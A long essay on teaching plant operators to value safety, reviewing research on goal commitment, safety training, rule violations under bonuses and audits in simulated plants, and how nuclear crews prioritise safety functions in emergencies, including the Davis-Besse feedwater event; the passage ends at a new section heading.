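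Small choices, such as letting trainees pick the order of their exercises, may achieve very little. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, pooled experiments that let people control part of their own practice while learning a movement. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish successes, they estimated the benefit at about 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. These experiments measured physical skill, so they do not refute Deci and colleagues.

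### Commitment and contact with the people affected

Goal commitment is a person's determination to reach a goal and keep trying when it gets hard. Psychologists disagreed for some years about whether people have to help set a goal to commit to it. Miriam Erez's experiments suggested that they did, while Gary Latham's suggested that people worked just as hard for a goal someone else had assigned. The two designed a set of experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and published them in 1988 as *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. Much of the disagreement came from how they had assigned the goals, because Latham had given people a reason and encouragement while Erez had given curt instructions. When people were given a reason, assigned goals did about as well as goals they had helped set.

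This is useful for plants, where operators are given most of their goals. But commitment makes people persist with poor goals too. The crew at Three Mile Island were strongly committed to keeping the pressurizer from filling. Instructors should therefore build commitment to the system goal, which in that case was keeping the core covered, and teach operators to give up the pressurizer level target when it stops serving that goal.

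Another method is to let people meet or read about those their work affects. In *Impact and the Art of Motivation Maintenance* (2007), Adam Grant and colleagues had some callers who raised money for a university spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship the money had paid for. A month later, those callers were spending more than twice as long on the phone each week as before. In *The Significance of Task Significance* (2008), Grant gave some lifeguards stories about rescues and others stories about how the job had helped lifeguards personally. Those who read about rescues went on to work more hours, and their supervisors saw them do more to help swimmers.

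Lifeguards are the closer comparison, because they also spend most of their time watching for something that rarely happens. But both studies were small, and they measured effort towards a single goal. Operators also have to weigh goals against each other, and meeting someone who depends on one goal could lead them to favour it. A power-station operator who has met a patient on a home ventilator may work harder to keep the supply on, but may also find it harder to cut load when a bearing overheats. A course that uses this method should introduce operators to people on both sides of the conflict, such as the patient and a mechanic who was in the turbine hall when a machine failed.

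### Active training and a guide for shift supervisors

Burke and colleagues compared ways of teaching safety in *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (2006). They pooled 95 studies covering 20,991 workers and ranked the training by how much trainees had to do, from lectures, videos and pamphlets at the low end to hands-on practice and imitating a skilled model at the high end. The most active methods were about three times as effective as the least active at building knowledge and skill, and were associated with fewer accidents and injuries. All the methods improved how safely people worked.

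Few of these studies assigned people to a method at random. When Robson and colleagues reviewed only randomised trials in 2012, they found strong evidence that training changes what workers do, but not enough to conclude that one active session beats one passive session. Neither team measured whether workers valued safety more, and active training could reduce injuries simply because people who have practised with a respirator can put it on properly.

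The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for the Selection, Training, and Qualification of Shift Supervisors* (1993) explicitly tries to teach values, using active methods. A shift supervisor is the most senior manager present during a shift at a nuclear facility. In one lesson, on keeping a broad view of operations, trainees are given a description of a task that puts the public at risk and explain what they would do to remove the risk. They discuss public safety with an experienced supervisor and work through past accidents. If the facility has a simulator, they then practise "advocating public safety" as the plant approaches a condition with less margin.

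Another lesson covers the facility's operating philosophy. When there are several ways to proceed, trainees have to pick the one with the greatest margin of safety, and when no procedure covers the situation, they have to act conservatively. They also have to explain, with examples, why a plant should give up a short-term benefit to keep its equipment sound in the long term. The operator with the hot bearing faced that decision. Elsewhere in the training, they practise admitting a mistake and asking for help.

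The department asks instructors to keep lectures to a minimum and to judge how far trainees have internalised the material from their contributions to discussions and their performance in the simulator. These methods can show that a supervisor knows how to argue for safety. But the trainee knows that the assessor wants caution, and no real output is lost in a simulator, so the assessor is observing what Krathwohl calls "responding". The guide is optional, and it is better evidence of what the department wanted supervisors to learn than of what they learned. The U.S. Department of Energy later reissued it as a handbook with the technical content unchanged.

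### What people say they value and what they do

The simplest way to measure whether people value a goal is to ask them. The American engineering educators Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues tested how far such answers can be trusted in *Authentic process safety decisions in an engineering ethics context* (2020). They gave 148 final-year chemical engineering students a written dilemma about a chemical plant in the path of a hurricane. Staff who stay to protect the plant may be hurt, but if they leave, an explosion may harm the neighbourhood. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much various considerations mattered to their decision. Over the following weeks, the students played *Contents Under Pressure*, a computer game in which they ran a plant for 15 days as a hurricane approached, and rated similar considerations during the story.

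In the survey, considerations about the wider public received an average rating of 4.64 and considerations about the student's own interests 3.66. In the game, the gap narrowed to 4.28 against 3.88. On questions that were almost identical in both, the rating for harm to the public fell from 4.78 to 4.08, a very large drop of 1.30 standard deviations, and the rating for harm to co-workers fell from 4.74 to 4.29. The rating for the student's own interests hardly changed.

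Stransky and colleagues think that the students recognised the survey as an ethics exercise and gave the answers they thought correct, whereas in the game they had to worry about a boss, time pressure and their reputation. That is plausible, but the two scales also had different labels, every student took the survey first, and only 37 students answered both versions of the question about the public. The researchers and their universities part-own the game and could profit from it. The study also compares two sets of ratings, so it does not show what the students chose.

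*Exploring Engineering Students' Decision Making Priorities in a Digital Plant Environment* (Stransky, Bodnar and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same game, examined the choices of 82 students by tracking their scores for safety, reputation and productivity, each of which could fall as low as minus 100. No student's safety score fell below minus 20, but 79% of students hit the minimum for productivity at least once. As a group, they put safety first. The game made that fairly easy. Storms came with a warning, and icons flashed before each choice to show which scores it would affect, which doesn't happen in a real control room when an operator puts off a pump test.

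Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In *Criteria Conundrum* (2023), Ritz, Stransky and colleagues interviewed three students about their priorities, inferred from roughly 300 choices in the game which priorities each had acted on, and then asked what they remembered. Two of the students put safety first in all three measures. The third, called Bradley in the paper, ranked safety second beforehand, played as if it came fourth, behind relationships, production and leadership, and afterwards recalled having put it first. Two of the three later said that the game reflected their priorities better than their own statements had. Three students are too few to show how common this is, but Bradley's case illustrates why an interview afterwards can't be relied on to correct a misleading questionnaire.

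A better measure, which follows from the definition of valuing, is what people do when a goal requires them to give something up and they do not think anyone is watching. The free period in Deci and colleagues' experiment was such a measure. An instructor could set a simulator exercise that is supposedly about meeting a tight start-up schedule, include a standby pump that is overdue for its test, and note who stops to test it. Plant records of how often a crew postpones tests, or reports slips that nobody else would have noticed, are also better evidence than a score on a safety questionnaire, provided that the crew is not simply responding to an audit. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out whether people know what the plant officially values.

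### Whether changed attitudes change conduct

One objection is that attitudes have little effect on what people do. The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research in *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) and found that measures of attitude rarely correlated with behaviour above 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Accidents fit this pattern. Stransky and colleagues cite the 2013 explosion at the Williams Olefins plant in Louisiana, which killed two people and injured 167. Probably no one there was against safety, but staff had changed the set-up of a process without the required safety review, which would have taken time and money.

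Much of the weakness in Wicker's correlations came from measuring attitudes to one thing and behavior toward another. Davidson and Jaccard demonstrated this in 1979 by asking women about contraception and checking two years later whether they had used the pill. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with use, while attitudes to using the pill in the next two years correlated at 0.57. Similarly, an operator's opinion of safety will predict very little about what they do, but their opinion about cutting load for a bearing that might be fine could predict a lot. Instructors should therefore teach and test attitudes to particular actions.

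Some people will still not notice that they are making a choice about safety. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel argue in *Blind Spots* (2011) that ethics training fails for this reason. The staff at Williams Olefins may have thought they were only making a decision about paperwork. The remedy is to have operators practise recognising safety choices when they are mixed in with routine ones.

Even a specific attitude only partly determines what people do. Ritz and colleagues draw on a theory by Fishbein and Ajzen that people's intentions depend on what they expect an action to lead to, how they think others will react to it, and whether they believe they can carry it out. A course can change the first of these beliefs and, with practice, the third, but operators learn how colleagues and managers will react mostly by watching them. The objection therefore holds for courses that praise safety in general,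 and a good course can indeed be undone at work. But it does not show that attitudes are useless, and the workers in Burke and colleagues' studies did work more safely after training.

### Values or loyalty to the employer

The other objection is that a company that teaches values will mostly teach loyalty to itself. The Department of Energy's guide gives some grounds for this worry. It lists support for the facility's policies and operating philosophy among the qualities to look for in a supervisor, suggests using the facility's own managers as instructors, and calls for each facility to adapt the objectives to its own values. The same lessons teach supervisors to advocate both public safety and the company's philosophy. These agree when the philosophy is sound, but they conflict if the company has started to compromise safety, and a supervisor who has absorbed the whole course will have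 learned to defend both.

Students may already be loyal to the company when they start training. Two of the three whom Ritz and colleagues interviewed justified their priorities by the company's needs. One valued safety precautions because neglecting them could damage the company, and Bradley said that "people make chemical plants to make money". Someone who values safety only for the company's sake has no reason to protect it when neglecting it would benefit the company. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a related danger, that learners who feel close to a teacher and capable of the task, but not free, may comply only to avoid feeling disloyal. Such an operator would cut the turbine's load to protect its bearings only if the supervisor cared about them.

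Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, an operator's intentions can fit a role that the employer has written badly, so the definition does not settle the matter. The phrase "some other relevant standard" allows a standard from outside the company, such as a duty to the public, but someone has to specify which standard applies.

Defenders of teaching values can argue that operators will otherwise learn them from the bonus scheme and the most cynical person on the shift. The argument is fair, but it justifies only courses in which the goal can count against the employer's interests. An instructor can check for this by giving trainees a case where the company's interest and the public's diverge, such as a manager's request to delay a repair until after an inspection. Trainees should have to argue against the manager, and someone from outside the plant should judge the argument. The reasons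 they hear should be about the people downwind and the crew in the turbine hall. If a company finds this exercise too awkward to run, its course is probably teaching loyalty to the company.

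## Safety against output in normal operation

Most conflicts between safety and output in normal operation are small, such as whether to put off a pump test until after the morning peak. A good course can prepare an operator to argue with a manager about a delayed repair, but the operator may go years without having that argument.

### How a shortcut becomes the normal way of working

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how a long series of such decisions can lead to accidents. He pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, overwork and accidents. People move around in this space as they adapt to each day's circumstances. Managers press for cheaper and faster work to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. Staff notice the pressures every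 day, but they may not know where that boundary is until they cross it.

A made-up example shows why experience is a poor guide here. A power station has a standby pump that develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, and only a test will reveal it. If crews test the pump monthly, a fault stays hidden for about two weeks, so the pump is useless on roughly one day in 120. If they test it only every three months, a fault stays hidden for about six weeks, and the figure rises to one day in 40. If the main pump fails once a year, both pumps will then be out of action about once in 40 years instead of once in 120. Most operators could work there for a whole career without finding out that the danger had tripled.

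Newcomers learn the three-month interval as the station's normal practice. In guidance for public transport, the National Academies call a regular shortcut like this a "routine violation". It often develops because supervisors have stopped enforcing the rule or because employees are overconfident in their skill.

Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to hold back this drift only while they continued. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. For the standby pump, a display could show the days since the last test and the current odds that the pump would fail to start.

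His model describes the forces at work but gives no way to measure how close a plant is to an accident, so it is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Drift is also not inevitable. A 1989 World Bank workshop discussed organisations that had learned to work efficiently close to the boundary while staying safe.

### The water-plant experiment

Researchers cannot ethically tempt real operators to break safety rules. *When the tension is rising* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2021) instead used a simulated plant that separates a mixture of solvent and water. Engineering students acted as the operators, and the analysis included 166 of them. They started up the plant once per simulated week, and each week lasted two minutes. The students thought they were trying out a training course and that their pay, up to €50 for four and a half hours, depended on how much they produced, but everyone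 received €50.

The students first learned a quick start-up procedure and used it for 12 weeks, earning up to €1.00 a week. The experimenters then announced that an explosion had destroyed part of a plant at the same fictional company, and that the company now banned the quick procedure and required a safe one with three extra steps. The extra steps left less time for production, so the most a student could produce in a week fell from 199 litres to 147, and the most they could earn fell to €0.80. The company's stated goal was now a safe start-up, but it still paid for output. The students worked for another 36 weeks while the software recorded which procedure they used.

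The software audited nine of those weeks. The students knew there would be audits, but not when or how many. Some students lost the whole week's pay if an audit caught them using the forbidden procedure. The others faced no fine, but earned a bonus of €0.80 for each audit they passed. The table shows the most a student could earn over the 36 weeks by always using the same procedure.

| Procedure used every week | Without audits | With fines | With bonuses |
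|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | €28.80 | €28.80 | €36.00 |
| Forbidden | €36.00 | €27.00 | €36.00 |

Brandhorst and Kluge chose these sums so that a student who always broke the rule would gain nothing by it. Under the fines, that student would even end up €1.80 worse off than one who always obeyed. But a student could still hope to gain by timing the violations well. A student who guessed all nine audit weeks correctly, and used the safe procedure only in those weeks, would have earned €34.20.

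On average, the students broke the rule in about six of the 36 weeks. The number of weeks varied so widely between students that a minority must have done much of the rule-breaking. Fines and bonuses had no detectable effect on how often students broke the rule.

Knowledge of the procedures made no detectable difference to rule-breaking either. Students who knew the procedures better produced more, but they broke the rule about as often as the others. The students had already practised the safe start-up and heard why the company had introduced it, so teaching the procedure again may not solve the problem.

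Brandhorst and Kluge also measured work-safety tension, an operator's sense that following safety rules gets in the way of production. For example, the questionnaire included the statement that productivity sometimes makes it necessary to deviate from safety regulations. Students who reported more tension broke the rule more often, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between students. The paper's summary nevertheless describes tension as a strong driver of violations. Breaking the rule may also explain some of the reported tension, since people who have broken a rule have a reason to say that it was necessary.

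After an audit, some students learned only whether they had followed the rule, while others also saw a list of the steps they had taken. Brandhorst and Kluge expected the list to improve compliance, but the students who saw it broke the rule more often, 7.47 times on average against 4.72. The list covered whichever procedure the student had used and marked each correct step in green, so it may have helped some students get better at the forbidden one. Instructors would be wise to give detailed feedback only on the safe procedure.

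The effect of feedback also depended on how the screen displayed pay. When it showed how much students had earned, those with the detailed list broke the rule 10.10 times on average and the others 3.61 times. When it showed how far they had fallen short of €1.00, the averages were 4.97 and 5.85. Brandhorst and Kluge suggest that the list made students more confident about taking a risk. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, so the experiment should be repeated before a plant redesigns its screens.

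All these results come from a small sample. The team calculated that they needed 360 students but aimed for 160 because each session was long and expensive. With under half the number they needed, they could easily have missed a real difference between fines and bonuses. The students had also practised the forbidden procedure far more than the safe one, so some violations may have been habit. Every student worked under the same conflict between pay and safety, so the experiment can't show how many violations the conflict caused.

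### Bonuses, audits and targets

*Incentive Schemes Increase Risky Behavior in a Safety-Critical Working Task* (Brandhorst and Kluge, 2022) reports a later experiment designed to remove that conflict. Half the pay depended on output and half on following the safe steps, and students could reach the output target safely. Students who kept what they earned each week broke the rule 0.67 times on average. A second group, whose earnings were topped up to €50 if they reached 90% of both the safety and the output targets, broke it 4.50 times. A third group received the €50 at the start and had to pay back any shortfall if they missed the 90%. They broke the rule 3.33 times, which was not reliably different from the second group.

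Brandhorst and Kluge think the prospect of a bonus made students try to maximise their earnings even though breaking the rule no longer paid. The 90% threshold may also have worked as an allowance, because a student who was safely above it could break the rule a few times and still receive the full €50. The experiment had only 59 participants, when the recommended number was 251, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with bonuses that include a safety target, which managers might assume are harmless.

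Telling people the odds of an audit can lead them to break safety rules more often. In a dissertation based on earlier experiments with the same simulated plant, *Understanding the determinants of safety-related rule violations*, von der Heyde (2015) gave 148 students the same audits but different information about them. Students told nothing about the odds broke the rule an average of 10.32 times in 36 weeks, compared with 11.89 times for those given a vague description, such as "a small number of plants", and 17.87 times for those given the exact odds.

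The students who knew the exact odds of an audit could work out whether cheating paid. A rule-breaker who was audited lost the week's pay of up to €1.00. The safe procedure was worth €0.80 a week. The forbidden one was worth an average of €0.95 when the company audited one plant in 20, €0.85 at three in 20 and €0.75 at five in 20, so obeying paid more only at the highest audit rate. Among the students who had some information about the odds, violations fell as audits became more frequent, averaging 5.74, 5.17 and 3.95 per 12-week quarter at the three rates. Among the students with no information, they stayed at about 3.4.

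Students also broke the rule in 40% of the weeks right after an audit, compared with 36% of other weeks, as though they thought another audit could not follow so soon. The first audit, however, made them more careful. Von der Heyde recommends occasionally auditing two weeks in a row, so that nobody can count on a week without an audit.

In another of the experiments, 79 students had four audits either early or late in the year. Over the whole year, the early group broke the rule an average of 7.68 times and the late group 10.67 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first half, when only the early group was being audited, it broke the rule 2.43 times and the late group 5.79 times. After its audits stopped, the early group's figure rose to 5.25. The late group, which by then was used to breaking the rule, hardly changed when its audits began. The audits had made the early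 group comply without leading it to internalise the rule.

The effect of showing pay as a loss is less clear. In both of these audit experiments, students whose screens showed a shortfall broke the rule more often, 15.44 times against 11.28 in one and 12.18 against 6.20 in the other. Brandhorst and Kluge found no such overall difference in 2021, and neither did von der Heyde in a further experiment. The production targets may explain part of this discrepancy. In the two audit experiments, the students who saw a shortfall also had a target that they could reach only with the forbidden procedure. In the 2021 experiment, the safe procedure could meet the target on the screen. A target that students could not reach safely may therefore have mattered more than showing pay as a loss.

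In that further experiment, students broke the rule about as often when it protected people living nearby as when it protected only the plant. Each student made only one decision and the neighbours were imaginary, so this is weak evidence about operators who live near their plants.

Von der Heyde found some evidence that practice helps people comply. In the experiment on audit odds, students who produced more with the safe procedure broke the rule less often, with a correlation of −0.30. People who follow a rule also get more practice at it, so the skill may be partly a result of complying. But someone who can do the safe start-up quickly also gives up less output by choosing it. This is a good reason to have trainees practise a new safety procedure until they are fluent, instead of stopping once they can get through it.

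### Conflicts on real shifts

Unlike the students, who had one rule, one temptation and no colleagues to ask, real operators have many rules, some of which make the work harder without making it safer. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 members of a Royal Netherlands Air Force flight squadron about what made their jobs difficult and how they coped. The researchers collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, and in 30 of them, following the rules held back its output.

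Booking land for an exercise, for example, involved a lot of paperwork and took at least two weeks. Staff put everything the authorities needed on a single sheet of A4, which was within the rules. They had no solution for emergency landings at civil airports. The aircraft could not take off again after sunset, so the squadron might have to guard it there overnight and do without it.

The squadron had worked out its own routine for 22 of the 33 situations. Twelve of the routines broke a rule or guideline, ranging from a personal learning goal to a rule about flying. Nobody outside the squadron could see seven of those twelve. The researchers rated most of the 22 routines as improving output, four as making the work safer and four as making it slightly riskier. They found only one that anyone had checked for new risks and only one that the squadron had shared with other units, so other squadrons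 missed out on the good ideas.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues chose this squadron because it seemed good at finding such solutions, and they judged the risks from what its members told them. The lead author also works at the air force's headquarters. The study is good evidence that hidden routines exist but much weaker evidence that they are mostly harmless.

Sometimes an operator cannot obey every rule at once. Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006), in *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, spent 40 hours observing five crews from one nuclear plant, in the control room and in a simulator. During a planned shutdown, the schedule called for instrument tests as soon as the reactor stopped, at 23:30. The test procedure allowed them only once the reactor was cold, which would take at least six more hours. The shift supervisor asked what the test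 did to the reactor's cooling circuit and sent the technician to find out which conditions the test actually required.

On the same shift, the crew needed a boiler for the early morning. The paperwork correctly listed boiler 1 as available, but an operator had heard that there was a scaffold beside it and was not sure what that meant. He tried boiler 2 instead, which the previous shift had not tested, and it failed to start. The crew did not learn that the scaffold was only holding up some pipes until he went to look at boiler 1. His caution was reasonable, but because nobody had written down why the scaffold was there, it led him to rely on the less thoroughly checked boiler.

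### Whether rules or local judgement should settle a conflict

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues build on a distinction by the safety researchers Andrew Hale and David Borys between two views of safety rules. On the first view, experts design rules in advance, following them keeps people safe, and each violation is a step towards an accident. On the second, rules are never complete, and experienced operators have to adapt them to situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

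The standby pump example supports having rules, because a crew can't learn from its own experience that late tests have made a rare accident three times as likely, but an engineer with records from many plants can work it out. Rules also take pressure off individuals, as participants in a wildland firefighting workshop noted in the US Forest Service's *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*. An operator who cuts the load because a rule requires it does not have to win an argument with the dispatcher. Finally, someone whose bonus depends on output is not the best judge of whether their own case deserves an exception.

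The contradictory shutdown instructions support the use of judgement equally well, because stricter obedience would not have helped. Strictness can also make matters worse. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues argue that when managers treat every departure from procedure as misconduct, operators hide their routines, and the organisation can then neither correct them nor learn from them. An inspector at such a plant might see perfect compliance because the crews have learned not to mention their departures.

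Most companies use some mixture of the two approaches, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety. Hale and Borys proposed one in which rules stay in force, but the people who follow them regularly discuss with their supervisors which ones need changing. This seems right, though it leaves open what an operator should do in the meantime. Operators can reasonably settle a conflict themselves if they can see the consequences in time to correct them. For example, if a one-page form leaves something out, someone will ask for it. Otherwise, operators need a firm rule and someone to call, as with a late pump test, which may do no visible harm for decades and then wreck the boiler.

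### What operators can learn to do

None of these researchers tested a course on handling such conflicts, so the case for the following lessons rests on the problems they found.

Operators need priority rules that are specific enough to use. *Behind Safety Violations*, a thesis on the oil and gas industry, found that clear messages from leaders about the priority of safety matter for compliance, as do clear rules that people understand. An operator can't tell from "safety first" whether a particular pump test counts as safety. A usable rule would be "An overdue standby-pump test comes before the morning load increase. Only the shift supervisor can postpone it, once, for up to 24 hours." Trainees should also learn the reason for the rule, including the calculations about hidden faults.

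A stopping rule sets in advance the point at which an operator will shut down or reduce output. It is useful because gradual changes are easy to excuse. When a turbine bearing has reached 94 degrees, 95 does not look much worse. An instructor could have trainees write down their limit before a simulated start-up, then let the temperature rise slowly towards it while a dispatcher asks for more power. Afterwards, the trainees would compare what they did with what they wrote. At a real plant, engineers should set the limit, and managers should agree beforehand to accept the lost output even if the bearing turns out to be fine.

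Trainees also need practice at reporting instructions they can't carry out. The nuclear shutdown would make a good exercise. A trainee might say: "The schedule has the tests starting now, but the test procedure requires a cold reactor, and that will take six hours. I'm holding the tests. Who can change the schedule?" The trainee has named the contradiction, said what will happen in the meantime and asked for a decision from someone with the authority to make it. Operators can respond to an unreachable target in the same way. A student at the simulated water plant could have pointed out that the safe procedure produces at most 147 litres a week, so a target of 199 requires the forbidden one. Real managers should take part in these exercises, because a trainee who learns to speak up and is then reprimanded for it at work will not speak up again.

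Finally, crews should learn what to write down. If they postpone a test, the log should record the reason, the output gained, who approved the delay and when the delay ends. It should also explain anything that might puzzle the next shift, such as "Boiler 1 tested and ready; the scaffold is holding up pipes and does not affect it." Crews should record their shortcuts too, including the ones that work well, but they will do so honestly only if managers use the log to fix rules more than to punish people. Managers who see in the log that three crews postponed the same pump test in one month can move it to a quieter hour before testing every three months becomes normal.

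## Choosing between goals in abnormal conditions and emergencies

Managers can take weeks to sort out a postponed pump test, but in an emergency the crew may have only minutes, and its main goal is different. According to Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues in *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, a nuclear plant in normal operation exists to make electricity at a profit, and safety is a limit on how it does so. Safety becomes the goal that operators work towards only in an emergency. Output then matters much less, but safety involves several goals that can conflict. For example, pumping extra water into a reactor can delay the repair of the system that removes its heat.

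### How emergency procedures rank safety goals

Emergency operating procedures, the written steps a crew must follow once it recognises an emergency, settle many of these conflicts in advance. Most of the procedures deal with a particular event, such as a burst pipe. The crew also monitors the critical safety functions, which it must maintain whatever the cause, in case it has misidentified the event. Westinghouse's *Design Process of the Farley Status Tree Monitoring System Displays* lists six of these functions, in an order based on how close the barrier each one protects is to the reactor core.

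| Order | Critical safety function | What the crew has to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown margin | The nuclear chain reaction stays stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | Water carries heat away from the fuel |
| 3 | Heat sink | Something outside the reactor, normally the steam generators, takes that heat |
| 4 | Thermal shock | The reactor vessel does not cool so fast under pressure that it might crack |
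| 5 | Containment environment | Conditions in the building around the reactor stay within limits |
| 6 | Coolant inventory | The cooling system holds the right amount of water |

The crew checks each function with a status tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. Each chain ends in one of four colour-coded results. The Westinghouse Owners Group's *Emergency Response Guideline Seminar Training Package* already included colour-coded trees in 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident.

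At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the colours are red, purple, yellow and green. Red means that a function is in jeopardy. The crew must stop the event procedure it is following, check that the reading is right, and start the procedure for restoring that function. Purple means a severe challenge to a function and requires the same response if nothing is red. If the worst colour is yellow, the crew may choose whether to switch, and if everything is green, it continues with the event procedure.

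A function's colour matters more than its position in the table. In *Q47 — CSF Priority and Monitoring*, a licence examination question, core cooling is purple and the heat sink is red. Core cooling is higher in the table, but the correct answer is to deal with the heat sink first. In another question, *Q46 — CSF Priority Implementation*, shutdown margin and core cooling are both purple, the heat sink is red and containment is green. The crew should again deal with the heat sink first. Once it was no longer red or purple, they would turn to shutdown margin, because functions of the same colour are dealt with in table order.

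This ranking saves the crew a lot of argument, because people with time to check their reasoning have already decided that a function close to failing comes before a more important one in less trouble. But the ranking covers only which function to restore first. The crew may still have to decide whether to take a step that helps one function and hinders another.

### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

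In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) looked at whether crews have to do more than follow the written steps. During regular retraining, up to 11 crews of four or five people from each of two nuclear plants went through two emergencies on training simulators. The researchers filmed the crews and analysed 38 runs, looking for anything the crews did that no procedure step had called for.

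One emergency was a leak from the high-pressure cooling system into a low-pressure one, like the leak that Mumaw and colleagues described. The other was a loss of the heat sink, made worse by a leaking relief valve. Each plant ran its own version of both. The researchers designed these emergencies to be hard to diagnose and to go beyond what the procedures fully covered, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often procedures fall short in real emergencies.

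Crews had to find and close the leak while working through the procedures towards the one for cooling the plant down. In one crew, two people followed the procedures while two others looked for the leak. This worked until the procedures required a cooling loop that the second pair had shut off. Because the two pairs had kept each other informed, the shift supervisor could say which half of the system was leaking and bring the other half back into service.

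Another crew found that its procedures formed a loop. At one step, the crew had to check whether the pressure was stable or rising. It was rising slightly, because the pumps were just outpacing the leak, so the crew moved to a procedure that required switching off all but one pump. The pressure then fell, so they had to return to the first procedure, where they would have to turn the pumps on again. The crew's technical adviser noticed that they would never reach the cooldown procedure this way. He suggested leaving the pumps off, so that the pressure would be falling when they reached the check again. An expert later told the researchers that it would have been better to turn the pumps on and disregard the check the second time, but both solutions depend on knowing what the steps are for.

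### A choice that crews did not know they had

The sharpest conflict came in one plant's version of the lost heat sink exercise. This type of reactor gets rid of its heat through steam generators, large boilers that need a steady supply of feedwater. In the exercise, the feedwater supply failed and never came back. The relief valve was also leaking, so the reactor was losing coolant. Ten crews ran the exercise, and the researchers excluded two runs in which an important safety system had started by accident.

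The leak made the water level in the pressurizer rise while the pressure fell, the combination that had misled the crew at Three Mile Island. All eight crews saw the level rise, and five worked out that there was a leak at the top of the tank. Four of those five decided to close the block valve, which could stop the leak and had few drawbacks. In the fifth, the supervising operator feared the valve might not reopen when he needed it. In most runs, the researchers kept the leak going even if the crew closed the valve, to see what the crew would do next.

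The remaining option was safety injection, which forces extra water into the reactor's cooling system. It would have made up for the leak, but it could have delayed restoring the heat sink. It might also have left the crews dependent on feed-and-bleed cooling, in which pumps push cold water into the reactor while hot water escapes through a relief valve. The procedure told the crews to block the automatic start of safety injection but allowed them to start it manually. Their only guidance was a caution that this "may be required if conditions degrade".

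Six crews discussed safety injection or feed-and-bleed during the exercise. Five decided against it, four of them because they could find no procedural guidance for it. Roth and colleagues count the sixth as deciding to inject, but also record that it delayed because its technical adviser said to wait. A seventh crew said afterwards that it would have injected if things had got worse. The eighth never realised there was a leak.

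Only four crews had read the caution aloud, and none of them brought it up when deciding what to do. When an instructor pointed it out afterwards, they did not think it had applied. Six of the eight believed they had to wait for an explicit criterion, such as the water in the reactor vessel falling below 40% on its gauge. The exercise ended well before that, so nobody knows whether they would have waited.

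One crew came closest to weighing the two goals. The vessel level had dropped from 97% to 80% and radiation was rising in the containment building. The supervising operator looked for a step that would let him act and found that feed-and-bleed required three of the four steam generators to be below 24%. Only two were, at 20%, and the other two were at 50%. He concluded that the core still had cooling, said "We have a problem but it is not yet critical", and told the crew he would rather keep trying to restore the heat sink. When he asked whether anyone disagreed, core cooling was yellow and the heat sink was red, and nobody objected.

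His decision fits the ranking, and waiting may well have been right for the other crews too. However, most of them did not know they had a decision to make. They were worried by what they saw, but nobody had told them clearly that they were allowed to act.

The version at the other plant supports this. There the crews did restore the feedwater, but then had to return to an earlier procedure that included steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews saw that those steps were inappropriate and skipped them. Their training and the procedure's background documents had made clear that they would have to use their own judgment. The plants and scenarios also differed in other ways, which limits the comparison, but it suggests that operators will use discretion when someone has taught them that they have it.

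### Hesitation at Davis-Besse

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a supervisor delayed an action that his procedure required, partly because of the cost. Early on 9 June 1985, the plant was running at 90% power when it lost its main feedwater. An operator trying to start the backup supply pressed the wrong two buttons. The shift supervisor corrected this in about a minute, but by then both backup pumps had shut down automatically, and two valves failed to reopen. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) counts 12 malfunctions in about half an hour.

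Without feedwater, both steam generators boiled dry, at which point the emergency procedure required feed-and-bleed cooling. This would have released radioactive coolant into the containment building and kept the plant shut for days of cleanup. An operator suggested it twice. The operations superintendent, by telephone, said to prepare for it if no feedwater was flowing within a minute. The shift supervisor waited for the operators working on the pumps and valves. He later told investigators that feed-and-bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had not wanted to take it before the procedure required.

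The procedure did require it by then. Both generators met its definition of "dry" shortly before 1:49 a.m., but nobody in the control room knew. One test was whether the water had fallen below 8 inches, but the gauge ran from 0 to 250. The other was whether the steam pressure was below a limit and still falling, and the control room had no recorder to show the trend. A computer display would have shown it, but both of its channels were out of order.

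Feedwater began to flow again less than three minutes later. The assistant shift supervisor had gone to start a spare electric pump, which the plant had isolated in January by closing four valves and taking out its fuses. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the job, but he did it in about four. The regular backup pumps followed soon afterwards, and the core was never uncovered.

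The delay did no harm, but the supervisor had less time than the plant's staff believed. They thought they had 30 minutes before they had to act, but draft calculations by Babcock & Wilcox supported this only if the spare electric pump was also working. Without that pump, starting feed-and-bleed at 30 minutes would have delayed the uncovering of the core from about 37 minutes to a little over an hour, but would not have prevented it.

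The NRC interpreted this as a "natural reluctance" to do anything that could lead to a long shutdown, and expected operators at other plants to feel it too. It asked for precise, clear instructions wherever a procedure calls for such a step. One night at one plant is weak evidence about operators in general, but airline pilots show a similar reluctance in many more cases.

### Landing from an unstable approach

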